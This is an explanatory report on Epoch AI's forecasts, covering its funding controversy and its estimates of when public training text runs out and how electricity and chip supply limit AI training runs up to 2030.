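# Epoch AI analyses that tempered claims of rapid AI progress

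## What Epoch AI is and why its findings matter to the argument over funding

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on artificial intelligence, tests AI models and forecasts how fast the technology will develop. Several of its analyses have given reason to expect slower progress than many people in the field were predicting. They cover the supply of text for training, the limits on chips and electricity, the time it will take to automate human work, and how much a high score on an AI test means.

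Epoch's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Critics accuse the foundation of paying for public alarm about AI. Its defenders reply that a foundation trying to create alarm would be unlikely to keep funding Epoch. Whether this is a good defense depends on what Epoch found and exactly what the critics allege.

### Origins and publications

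Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers. Jaime Sevilla, now its director, was then doing a doctorate in AI. In a 2024 interview, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, he told the podcast host Filan that the project came out of his frustration at finding almost no systematic study of the trends behind AI, apart from one 2018 OpenAI post. He and Pablo Villalobos started recording the size of each model and the resources used to train it for about a hundred important papers. The group produced a paper from this data in early 2022, and its success led the volunteers to set up a permanent organisation, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*.

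Epoch AI was founded in April 2022, according to its *2022 impact report*. Its founding announcement names seven founders: Sevilla, Villalobos, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. It also names Open Philanthropy as a close collaborator, so the tie to the foundation dates from Epoch's founding. The founders aimed to clarify "when and how transformative AI capabilities will be developed", where "transformative" means having an effect on society as large as that of the industrial revolution. They listed grantmakers first among the people whose decisions the work should inform. Epoch now describes itself more broadly and puts more weight on neutrality.

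Epoch's oldest product is its database of AI models, to which it has added databases on chips, data centres and companies. It publishes long reports and papers, a newsletter called Gradient Updates, and Data Insights, which are short investigations each built around one graph. It runs existing benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for AI models) and makes its own. The best known of these is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. Since October 2025 Epoch has published the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score that combines results from at least four benchmarks.

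The front page of Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, carries a notice that the posts give the views of their authors, some of whom are guests, and are "not necessarily endorsed by Epoch as a whole", unlike the formal reports and papers. The newsletter is now a large part of Epoch's output. According to the 2025 impact report from Epoch AI (2026), Epoch published 40 issues that year, ten times as many as in 2024, along with 38 Data Insights and 14 reports and papers. The number of reports and papers fell by 30%. A news story with the words "Epoch argues" may well be about an essay by one or two people.

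A signed essay that predicts slow progress does not show that Epoch as an institution expects it, and Epoch may publish the opposite view a week later. Sevilla wrote in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that his staff disagree even on whether advancing AI will be good for society. But Epoch chose to publish the essay under its own name, with its donors' money. If its largest donor would rather not have seen that view in print, publishing it is some evidence of Epoch's independence, even if few of the author's colleagues agree.

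### Compute, tokens and scaling

Most of Epoch's forecasts rest on a few quantities. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training means adjusting them until the model predicts text well. The model reads the text in tokens, units of about 0.8 of an English word. Each token costs roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter during training, which gives a standard approximation:

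training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. "Scaling" means increasing this total, and companies do it because models have improved fairly regularly as the total grew. For a fixed amount of compute, the best result comes from using about 20 tokens per parameter, as in this example. If a company quadruples its compute and keeps that ratio, it doubles both the parameters and the text, so scaling depends on how much people have written as well as on computer chips.

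In 2024 Sevilla told Filan that the training compute of notable models was growing about fourfold a year, while better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three a year. Chips were improving much more slowly, providing around 35% more computation per year for the same money, and Sevilla attributed most of the remaining growth in training compute to companies' willingness to spend more. Spending cannot quadruple every year for long, and he roughly expected the fast growth to last until about the end of the decade, perhaps a little longer, and then slow.

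These numbers are less certain than they look on a graph, because the leading companies have largely stopped publishing them. Epoch's researchers estimated the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra in two ways. They based one estimate on the chips Google probably had and how long it probably used them. For the other, they compared the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they knew. The two estimates roughly agreed, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Sevilla told Filan that the figure could be off by a factor of five.

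### The charge against the funders

The news site Politico brought the critique of "doom funding" to a wide public in October 2023. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He described a network that pushes policymakers to put "AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda", possibly at the expense of other worries and to the benefit of the big AI companies.

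The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has made this charge the longest. Her film review, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), describes "a well-oiled machine" behind AI panic, and in earlier articles she added up the funding. In December 2023 she counted half a billion dollars, mostly from Open Philanthropy, given by organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity by evidence and calculation. She left out money for nearer problems such as privacy and job losses. A year later her total was $1.6 billion, though this included $665 million that the Future of Life Institute had made from a gift of cryptocurrency. She concluded that fear of human extinction from AI is a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one.

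David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, took up her research in November 2025 and wrote of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) recounts in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms, and blamed "propaganda money" for the American figure. The poll does not establish this, because the two countries differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's funding. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work on both the risks and the benefits of AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the donors' worries.

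The dispute over funding is about how the money affected the people who received it. Nobody seriously disputes that the money exists, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to make elite institutions take existential risk from AI seriously. The claim that matters most for a research body comes from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, which says the funding influenced "not only the research agenda but also public discourse and political decisions".

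Epoch is hardly the critics' main target. It is not mentioned in Weiss-Blatt's reviews of 2023 and 2024, in *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, her long Techdirt attack on the movement's aims, or in Roytburg's account of Sacks. The passage of Bordelon's article reprinted in Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) names three think tanks: RAND, Georgetown's CSET and the Center for a New American Security. Weiss-Blatt has also drawn a map of the field with hundreds of entries. Epoch could easily be on it, given its donors, but its inclusion would not be a claim about any of its findings.

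The closest precedent is Weiss-Blatt's criticism of AI Impacts, a forecasting group that also took money from Open Philanthropy and that Sevilla accepts as a close analogue of Epoch. In April 2023 she examined the group's survey of machine-learning researchers, which campaigners had cited to claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction. Of the 738 respondents, only 149 answered the first of two questions on extinction and only 162 answered the second. She then looked at the group's donors and staff and concluded that it had an "inherent bias". Anyone can check the response counts, whoever paid for the survey, but the charge of bias is an inference from the group's funding and hiring, and it would apply to Epoch with little change.

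### What the charge predicts

The critics have not said what they would expect of Epoch, so readers have to infer it, and the answer depends on how strong a claim they think the critics are making.

If funding determined Epoch's conclusions, its results should lean towards fast progress, because AI looks most urgent when it seems likely to arrive soon. Epoch should seldom publish reasons to expect a slowdown, and should hedge them heavily when it does. Its forecasts should mostly turn out to have overstated the speed of progress. A tempering finding, meaning a result that gives reason to expect slower progress than some named view, is therefore evidence against this kind of influence, which is why people cite such findings.

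A milder criticism is that funding only affects who does the research and what they study. Under this view, a foundation that worries about powerful AI gives grants to researchers who already think the subject is important, and they study it honestly. Any single result may point to fast or slow progress, and the bias is in the choice of question. Epoch's founding aim fits this criticism fairly well, because the founders asked when and how transformative AI would arrive, not whether it would. An estimate of the year when training text will run out doesn't challenge the assumption that transformative AI will arrive, so findings that temper claims of rapid progress don't count against this criticism.

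A worried foundation might also pay for sober numbers because it needs them. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote in a testimonial for Epoch AI that the foundation's grant strategy depends on how soon advanced AI will come, and that Epoch's reports often supply the estimates. The testimonial appeared in a grantee's own impact report, so it should be given less weight. Still, a donor in that position would want accuracy, and accurate research would produce a mixture of fast and slow results. The same mixture would result if the milder form of the critique were true. Findings that temper claims of rapid progress can therefore be evidence against the idea that money buys conclusions, but not evidence for one of these other two explanations over the other.

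A few hand-picked analyses can't show much about Epoch's work as a whole, since it published more than a hundred items in 2025 alone. Any count of its findings should also include those that give reason to expect faster progress than a particular named view predicts.

### Timelines and risk

A further gap in the defenders' argument is that a forecast of slow progress is not a forecast of safety. "Timelines" are estimates of how long it will take until AI reaches some stated level, such as being able to do all the work that people do remotely. Risk is the chance that something goes badly wrong, and it has two parts:

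P(catastrophe from AI by some year) = P(such AI exists by then) × P(catastrophe, given that it exists)

Timelines directly affect only the first factor. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, puts the second factor at about 12% if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) arrives by 2070. A reader who thinks AGI is 80% likely to arrive by then gets a total risk of 9.6%, while one who thinks it is 40% likely gets 4.8%. Both readers consider the technology equally dangerous, but the second estimates a lower risk for the period up to 2070 because they think AGI is less likely to arrive by then.

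The two factors are not entirely independent, since slower progress leaves more time to prepare. But Sevilla told Filan that on some days he thinks more time would be better for society, and on others that it would be better to move faster and use capable AI to help solve the safety problem. Two of Epoch's founders drew opposite practical conclusions from the same data. One left to start an AI safety organisation, and the other left to start a company that aims to automate work.

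Epoch's tempering findings bear more on the urgency of AI risk than on the danger itself. A donor can greatly fear advanced AI and not expect it until 2060, so long timelines from Epoch would not contradict that donor's beliefs. They would weaken the case for emergency legislation this year, which is harder to justify if the danger is forty years away.

### Four questions to ask of each analysis

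Quoting "Epoch found that AI will slow down" settles very little without some further facts about the analysis behind the quotation.

- Does the result give reason to expect slower or faster progress, and compared with whose view? A forecast that AI will automate most work by 2045 is a tempering finding for someone who expected 2030 and a startling one for an economist who expected nothing of the kind this century. Without a baseline the label means nothing.
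- How confident were the authors? Epoch's researchers often give wide ranges and list the ways in which they could be wrong, and a newspaper headline usually keeps only the middle of the range. A cautious estimate that others repeated as a firm prediction is weak evidence of what Epoch believed.
- Who stood behind it? It may be an institutional report, a paper with outside co-authors, work that a client ordered, or one person's essay in Gradient Updates.
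- What has happened since? Some of the forecasts are now old enough to check. A wrong forecast is not in itself a sign of bias, because honest forecasters are wrong all the time. Errors that nearly all fell on the side of the funder's worries would be another matter.

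## Estimates of when training text runs out

In 2022 six researchers at Epoch forecast that AI companies would use up the world's stock of good text in about 2024. Two years later the same six, all founders of the organisation, moved the date to about 2028. Both forecasts gave reason to expect slower progress than if companies could keep enlarging their models for as long as they could buy chips. But the researchers did not expect the shortage to slow progress much, and that expectation has held up better than their original date of 2024.

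### The 2022 forecast

In early 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist estimated that there was too little good text to train a model more than 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla, the DeepMind model behind the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Later that year, Epoch's Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) turned this comparison into a forecast in *Will we run out of data?* They projected how much text companies would train on and how much would exist, and estimated the year when the first amount would reach the second.

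The largest training sets of October 2022 held about 2 trillion words, and their size had been doubling every 15.8 months. The authors extended that trend, but it rested on a decade of unusually fast growth in computing power, which might not last. So they also made a projection from the computing power they expected companies to have, assuming that companies would split it between model size and text in the compute-optimal way.

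Supply was much harder to estimate. The authors estimated the world's stock of text in five ways, some of them very rough. For one, they assumed that each person speaks or writes 5,000 to 20,000 words a day and that digital devices record between 0.5% and 50% of those words. For another, they multiplied the number of internet users by 10,000 to 100,000 words a year. The results ranged from about 100 trillion words, based on a public archive of web pages called Common Crawl, to about 100,000 trillion for all recorded speech. Combining the five gave a median of 740 trillion words and a 90% interval from 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion. The authors had the least confidence in the two theoretical models that produced the highest estimates.

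Most of that text is of poor quality, and companies preferred books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and carefully filtered web pages. To work out how much of this better text exists, the authors estimated the number of words in digitised books, papers and public code, and assumed that these make up 30% to 50% of a good training set. This gave 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

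Nine trillion is four and a half times the largest dataset of 2022, or a little over two doublings, so a hand calculation from the middle values puts the end of high-quality text in mid-2025. The paper's simulation, which drew each quantity from its range, gave a median of mid-2024 on the historical trend, with a 90% interval from 2023.5 to 2025.7. The projection from compute gave almost the same date. For low-quality text, the median was 2032 on the historical trend and 2040 on the compute projection.

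The authors' estimates of the size of the low-quality stock differed a thousandfold, but they could still date its end to within about a decade because demand grows exponentially. If demand doubles every 16 months, a stock a thousand times larger lasts only about 13 years longer.

### The 2024 revision

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) stopped dividing text into good and poor and instead estimated a single "effective stock" of public human-written text. This stock excludes text too poor to train on and accounts for training on the rest more than once. Their central estimate was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

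The estimate starts from the size of Google's index, which Google does not publish. Villalobos and colleagues measured how often each of 100 words appears in a large sample of clean web pages, then looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages, which was the median of their estimates. In an August 2024 report on how far training could scale by 2030, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after duplicates are removed. This total is then reduced to account for filtering and increased to account for training on the same text repeatedly. For example, if repetition makes a text worth three times its length, an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens means keeping about a fifth of the raw 500 trillion.

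Two experiments by other researchers explain most of the change since 2022. Penedo and colleagues showed in 2023 that carefully filtered web text can train a better model than curated collections of books and papers. There is far more web text than curated text, so this raised the estimate of good text about fivefold. The same year, Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model can train on the same text several times without learning noticeably less from it, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Together, these changes raise the 2022 stock of about 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, most of the way to the new central figure.

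The estimated stock had grown thirtyfold, but the projected date for using it up moved by only about four years. O'Brien (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out* that the text in training sets was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, demand grows thirtyfold in 3.7 years. The new estimate of the stock spans a tenfold range, which corresponds to a difference of about two and a half years in the date. The authors' 80% interval for full use of the stock was 2026 to 2032.

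### Working out the date from compute

Anyone can check the compute side of the 2024 forecast with the usual approximations, C = 6ND for training compute and D = 20N for the compute-optimal split, where N stands for parameters and D for tokens. Replacing N with D/20 gives

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 D²

and therefore

D = √(C/0.3)

Putting 300 trillion tokens into the first equation gives 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP as the largest compute-optimal run that the stock allows.

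Villalobos and colleagues gave a higher figure, 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and expected companies to reach it in 2028. By the second equation, that much compute requires about 410 trillion tokens. The figure is higher because it accounts for new text. Epoch expected the web to grow by about half by 2030, or roughly 7% a year, which would increase the stock from 300 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 390 trillion in 2028. Projected demand meets supply at that larger stock. The date barely changes, because compute growing fourfold a year would cover the difference between the two compute totals in about five months.

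### Overtraining and undertraining

Companies often deliberately train models on more than 20 tokens per parameter. A company trains a model once but pays to run it every time a customer uses it, and running it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. A smaller model trained on more text can perform about as well as a larger one and costs less to run. Training beyond the compute-optimal ratio is called overtraining, and it was already normal in 2024. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the compute-optimal ratio.

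If a company overtrains a model by a factor of k, it uses 20 × k tokens per parameter. The equation becomes C = 0.3 D²/k, so the text runs out at a lower level of compute. The figures for a stock of 300 trillion tokens are as follows.

| Overtraining factor | Parameters | Compute when the text runs out | Epoch's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (compute-optimal) | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2028 |
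| 5 | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2027 |
| 100 | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2025 |

The dates assume that compute grows fourfold each year. At that rate, a run needing a fifth of the compute becomes possible 1.2 years sooner, and one needing a hundredth 3.3 years sooner. Subtracting these from 2028 and rounding gives 2027 and 2025. The run in the last row needs only about five times the compute that Epoch estimated for Google's Gemini Ultra.

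The factors of 5 and 100 came from a simple model of a company's profits. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that customers buy more of an AI model's output when it is better or cheaper, and calculated which combination of parameters and text would earn the most from a fixed computing budget. When they assumed that demand responded only modestly to price, the most profitable ratio was close to 20 tokens per parameter. It was about five times that with stronger responses to price, and about a hundred times with strong responses to both price and quality. They chose plausible values for these responses rather than measuring them. The 2025 date therefore depends on one extreme set of assumptions and should not count as a failed forecast.

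A company that has run out of text can go the other way and undertrain, which means adding parameters while the dataset stays the same size. The standard formula for a model's avoidable error shows how far this goes:

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the error that better training could remove, and the constants A, B, a and b come from experiments. Adding parameters shrinks the first term towards zero, but the second term stays the same while D is fixed, so the error can never fall below B/Dᵇ. The authors calculated that with 300 trillion tokens, undertraining could bring gains equal to as much as a hundredfold increase in ordinary scaling, but would need 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They thought that even if nobody found new data, this could keep progress going for another three to six years after the text ran out, more slowly each year, before it levelled off.

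### Images, video and private messages

Two months after the 2024 paper, Epoch AI published a scaling report estimating that the data available by 2030 would support training runs of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. The upper figure is 4,000 times the limit in the paper. The evidence had hardly changed, but the scaling report counts more kinds of data, and its upper figure comes from multiplying several generous assumptions.

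Text alone would allow a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP if companies used the entire indexed web once. The internet also holds perhaps 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch guessed that each image or second of video is worth about 22 tokens of text, which adds roughly 400 trillion tokens. The value of 22 is uncertain because it comes from an unusually efficient way of encoding pictures, and one model of the time used 1,024 tokens for an image. Public audio adds at most about 100 trillion tokens.

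Epoch illustrates the top of the range by starting with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video. It assumes that this total doubles by 2030, that filtering removes 80% of it, and that models train on the remainder ten times, which gives a little over 20 quadrillion tokens. Because compute rises with the square of the data, an approximately fiftyfold range in tokens becomes a more than three-thousandfold range in FLOP. The bottom of the range, 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, is almost the same as the paper's ceiling.

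The 2024 paper had also considered images and video, and found that including them would not change its conclusions much. The two publications are easier to reconcile when the difference is measured in years rather than FLOP. Epoch thought that including images and video could plausibly triple the data. That would permit a training run nine times as large, but on the existing trend, training runs would grow ninefold in only about 19 months.

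Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text, and messaging apps about another quadrillion. Using all of it would postpone the shortage by a similar period, about a year and a half. They doubted that companies would do so, because it would gravely violate users' privacy, the writing is probably worse than ordinary web text, and it is split among rival companies.

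In the scaling report, Epoch found that electricity and chips would limit training more tightly than data. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. By the equation above, a compute-optimal run of that size needs about 800 trillion tokens, well over twice the central estimate of usable public text. The report's main conclusion therefore depends on companies finding something besides new human writing to train on, or on the stock of text being near the top of the estimated range.

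### Text written by machines

The most discussed substitute is synthetic data, or training material that an AI model produces. Epoch AI left it out of the estimates above but thought it would probably help. The main argument for it is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A model can write a thousand attempts at a programming problem, a computer can test each one, and the next model can train on those that pass. Much the same method works in mathematics. By 2024 Meta was using synthetic data to improve how Llama 3.1 handled long documents, languages other than English, and software tools.

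Epoch also estimated how much compute it would take to replace natural text entirely with synthetic text. Suppose a company has a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens using 6ND FLOP, and wants to train a successor with ten times the compute. The successor needs about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens, so training it takes 60ND FLOP. The old model could generate those tokens at 2N FLOP each, or about 6ND FLOP in total, but the text would be no better than its usual output. Earlier work at Epoch suggested that having a model reason step by step raises its output to the level of a model trained with ten times the compute, but also makes running it take about ten times as much compute. Generating the text this way would take about 63ND FLOP, roughly as much as the training. Synthetic data would therefore double the total compute needed, and on the trend of the time companies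 doubled their compute every six months.

The estimate is speculative, as Epoch acknowledged, and in August 2024 nobody had shown the method working at scale in the main training of a leading model. Models trained on the output of other models can also get worse, a problem called model collapse. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told O'Brien that such training was like photocopying a photocopy. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said a month earlier that his company was experimenting with large amounts of synthetic data, but that it would be "very strange" if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in. Filtering the output reduces the danger when its quality can be tested reliably, but helps less with essays or historical judgement, where the checker can also be wrong.

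Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem, because the model improves by attempting tasks and being scored on the results. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go this way, using about 100 times more compute to simulate games than to train the model. A company that trains a language model on problems with checkable answers can likewise use a great deal of compute without needing much new human text. The reasoning models that appeared from 2024 onwards rely on such training, and Epoch later found that AI progress sped up around the time they arrived. Even an accurate forecast of when text runs out may therefore be a poor guide to how fast AI improves.

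### What the authors believed and what readers heard

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) called their own assumptions "unrealistic" in the summary of *Will we run out of ML data?* on Epoch's website, because they had assumed that current trends would continue and that nobody would find a much more efficient way to use data. They estimated a chance of about 20% that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. This figure was the geometric mean of answers from a poll of some Epoch staff, not an output of the model.

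The 20% figure allows for companies adapting, so it is compatible with the paper's statement that the good text would almost surely run out before 2027 if trends continued. The authors pointed out that AI developers had never been short of unlabelled data, so they had made little effort to use it efficiently and probably had many easy improvements left to make.

Villalobos and colleagues took the same position in 2024. They wrote that progress beyond 2030 would need new methods, most likely synthetic data, learning from images and other material, and more efficient use of data. Companies were spending far less on data than on compute, and the authors assumed they would shift money to data as it became scarce. "We expect such efforts to succeed," they concluded. The argument is reasonable but has little measurement to support it. The best evidence is their estimate that better methods reduce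 the compute needed by a factor of about 2.5 each year, but they did not know how much of that reduction came from using less data.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) published a peer-reviewed version of the forecast, *Position*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The forecast was as close to an official view as anything Epoch produces.

The news coverage was gloomier. O'Brien's story ran under a headline that human-written text could run out "as early as 2026", the first year of the interval. In the story itself, he was more balanced. He gave the whole range, quoted Papernot's view that AI developers do not necessarily need ever larger models, and mentioned that supporters of effective altruism funded Epoch, but he left out that the authors expected the workarounds to succeed. Part of the gloomy tone came from Tamay Besiroglu, one of the authors, who told him "There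 is a serious bottleneck here" and compared the search for text to a gold rush that uses up a natural resource.

The 2022 date circulated again through Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The Information, a technology news site, reported a forecast from one edition that high-quality text would probably run out "sometime this year", and warned that language models might soon hit a "quality wall". The forecast resembles Epoch's 2022 result. The article discussed GPT-4 and Claude 3, and by then experiments on filtering and repetition had already undermined the forecast. The Information added that there was evidence the position was less bad than the forecast suggested.

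By 2026 some readers were using the forecast as an argument against AI's prospects in general. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, a commentary on that year's AI Index, describes concern among leading researchers about "peak data", repeats the range of 2026 to 2032, and concludes that growth in AI's abilities may be nearing a "structural ceiling". Epoch's researchers had given that range for the year in which companies would use all the public human text. They expected AI to keep improving afterwards and disclaimed the belief that it would reach a ceiling.

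### The forecasts against events

Meta announced Llama 3 in 2024, the median year of Epoch AI's 2022 forecast. The model's 15 trillion training tokens are about 12 trillion words, more than Epoch's central estimate of 9 trillion for all high-quality text. Demand for text therefore grew about as fast as Epoch expected, or somewhat faster. Epoch underestimated the supply because it had defined high-quality text by what companies were using in 2022, and companies then learned to use the rest of the web.

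The data papers hedge a lot, which is consistent with the critics' charge in the funding dispute. But honest forecasters would have hedged too, and events so far have supported the hedging. The 2022 estimate also erred in the opposite direction from the supposed bias, making an obstacle to AI progress look closer than it was.

The 2024 forecast is harder to judge because its 80% interval began only this year. If training sets had kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, the largest would now contain around 90 trillion. That is just below the low end of Epoch's range for the effective stock and less than a third of the central estimate. On that trend, the text would run out in about the second half of 2027, a little earlier than the median for compute-optimal training. Llama 3's heavy overtraining would help explain the earlier date.

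Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still treats the question as open in a highlighted passage headed "Will Models Run Out of Data?". According to Data Stewards, the Index found that synthetic data was not yet a full substitute for human data, particularly in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. This finding supports the authors' caution about synthetic data in general text, but it is less relevant to mathematics and programming, where automatic checks are available.

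Outsiders are also losing the ability to check how much text AI companies have used. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that the average score in a Stanford index of AI companies' openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most secretive categories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have in effect stopped disclosing their models' parameter counts. Dividing a model's training compute by six times its parameter count gives a rough estimate of how much text it was trained on. Epoch still estimates compute for many leading models, but outsiders can't do this calculation without the parameter count, so a company could use up the remaining public text without their noticing.

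## Physical limits on training runs up to 2030

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which Epoch AI published in August 2024, examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It compared the limits set by electricity, chips, data and the delays that build up when a very large number of chips work on one model. Electricity and chips looked scarcer than text. Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. Such a run would use about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which had itself used about 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-2.

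Extrapolating existing growth gives almost the same number. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024. Growth of 4.1 times a year multiplies that by nearly 5,000 in six years, which gives about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch was therefore checking whether the world could supply what the trend would require.

### The electricity for one run

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server roughly doubles that, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth, so the total is about 1,700 watts per chip. The cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW), about as much as 23,000 American households use on average.

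With nothing else changed, a run 5,000 times larger would need 135 gigawatts (GW), more than a quarter of the average output of all American power stations. Epoch AI expected three changes to bring this down:

- Chips would do about 4 times as much computation per watt by 2030. Their efficiency had improved by 28% a year since 2010, which compounds to slightly more than that over six years.
- Companies would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, storing each number in half the space. An H100 does twice as many operations per second this way for the same power.
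- Runs would last 3 times as long, because their length had been growing by 20% a year. Llama 3.1 405B took 72 days, so this means about seven months. A longer run needs the same energy but draws it more slowly.

Together these divide the power by 24:

5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200

200 × 27 MW ≈ 6 GW (after rounding)

The result depends on all three changes. The table shows the power needed for the same run if one of them does not happen, and the largest run that 6 GW would then support.

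| What fails | Power for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Largest run on 6 GW | Growth lost, at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 GW | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | none |
| Arithmetic stays at 16 bits | 11 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 6 months |
| Runs still last 72 days | 17 GW | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 10 months |
| Chips get no more efficient | 23 GW | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1 year |
| All three | 135 GW | 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.3 years |

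A single failure sets growth back by at most a year. Some failures would also partly cancel out. In the full model behind the report, training runs tend to get longer when chips improve slowly, because a company then gains less by waiting for better hardware.

### Where 6 GW could come from

Epoch AI thought that a single site could have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its data centre in Pennsylvania, though two utilities were trying to limit it to 300 MW. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing a campus that might need 5 GW. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that sites for 1 GW existed but that finding one for 5 GW would be hard. Northern Virginia, the country's biggest cluster, had about 5 GW across nearly 300 data centres. Even with 5 GW at one site, a company would have to train for more than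 300 days to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A 100-day run would reach about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

A company can get more power for a training run by spreading it over several sites. American data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024 and would reach about 90 GW by 2030 if they grew 15% a year. Ordinary internet and cloud services used 37 GW of the 2024 capacity and would need about 60 GW by 2030, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch guessed that the leading company would hold a third of that and could put 80% of its share, or about 8 GW, into one training run.

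That is barely enough. The 30 GW is the difference between two much larger numbers, so a small change in either affects it a lot. If ordinary services grew by 11% a year, the top of the forecasts Epoch consulted, instead of 8%, they would need 69 GW. The leading company's run would then get about 5.5 GW, slightly less than it needs. Epoch's own range for a distributed run was 2 to 45 GW.

When several data centres share a training run, the volume of data they exchange limits the run more than the distance between them. They have to exchange results after every batch, the portion of text that a model processes before each update of its parameters. Epoch estimated that each exchange would take 110 milliseconds on a hypothetical 11,000 km fibre loop around the United States. That would allow about 240 million exchanges in 300 days, enough for a run far larger than 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A connection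 through one of the best network switches of 2024 would have limited the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so companies would need many switches and fibres in parallel. Epoch considered this affordable, and Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres.

Companies could also pay for new power stations. Epoch AI calculated that building and running gas plants with carbon capture would have cost about 20% as much as the chips in 2024, and that power would cost 40% as much as the chips by 2030. The United States added a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010, so a large expansion has a precedent. But new transmission lines take about ten years, and the average wait for a grid connection had reached five years. Epoch AI could not tell how far money would overcome these delays, so it assumed no more power than utilities and analysts were already forecasting. Its power limit therefore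 depends partly on forecasts of what others will build, and a company that started three to five years ahead might exceed it.

### Chips

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 16 million H100s six months at 40% of their top speed. Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre chips of all kinds in 2023, and forecasters expected it to ship up to 2 million H100s in 2024.

The main difficulty in making more chips was a shortage of advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and of the fast memory itself, which was nearly sold out until 2026. Silicon was less of a constraint, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, needed only about 5% of its capacity on the relevant production lines to make 2 million H100s. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity during 2024 and planned to add 60% a year through 2026. Epoch AI projected from such plans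 that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, while each new chip also became faster.

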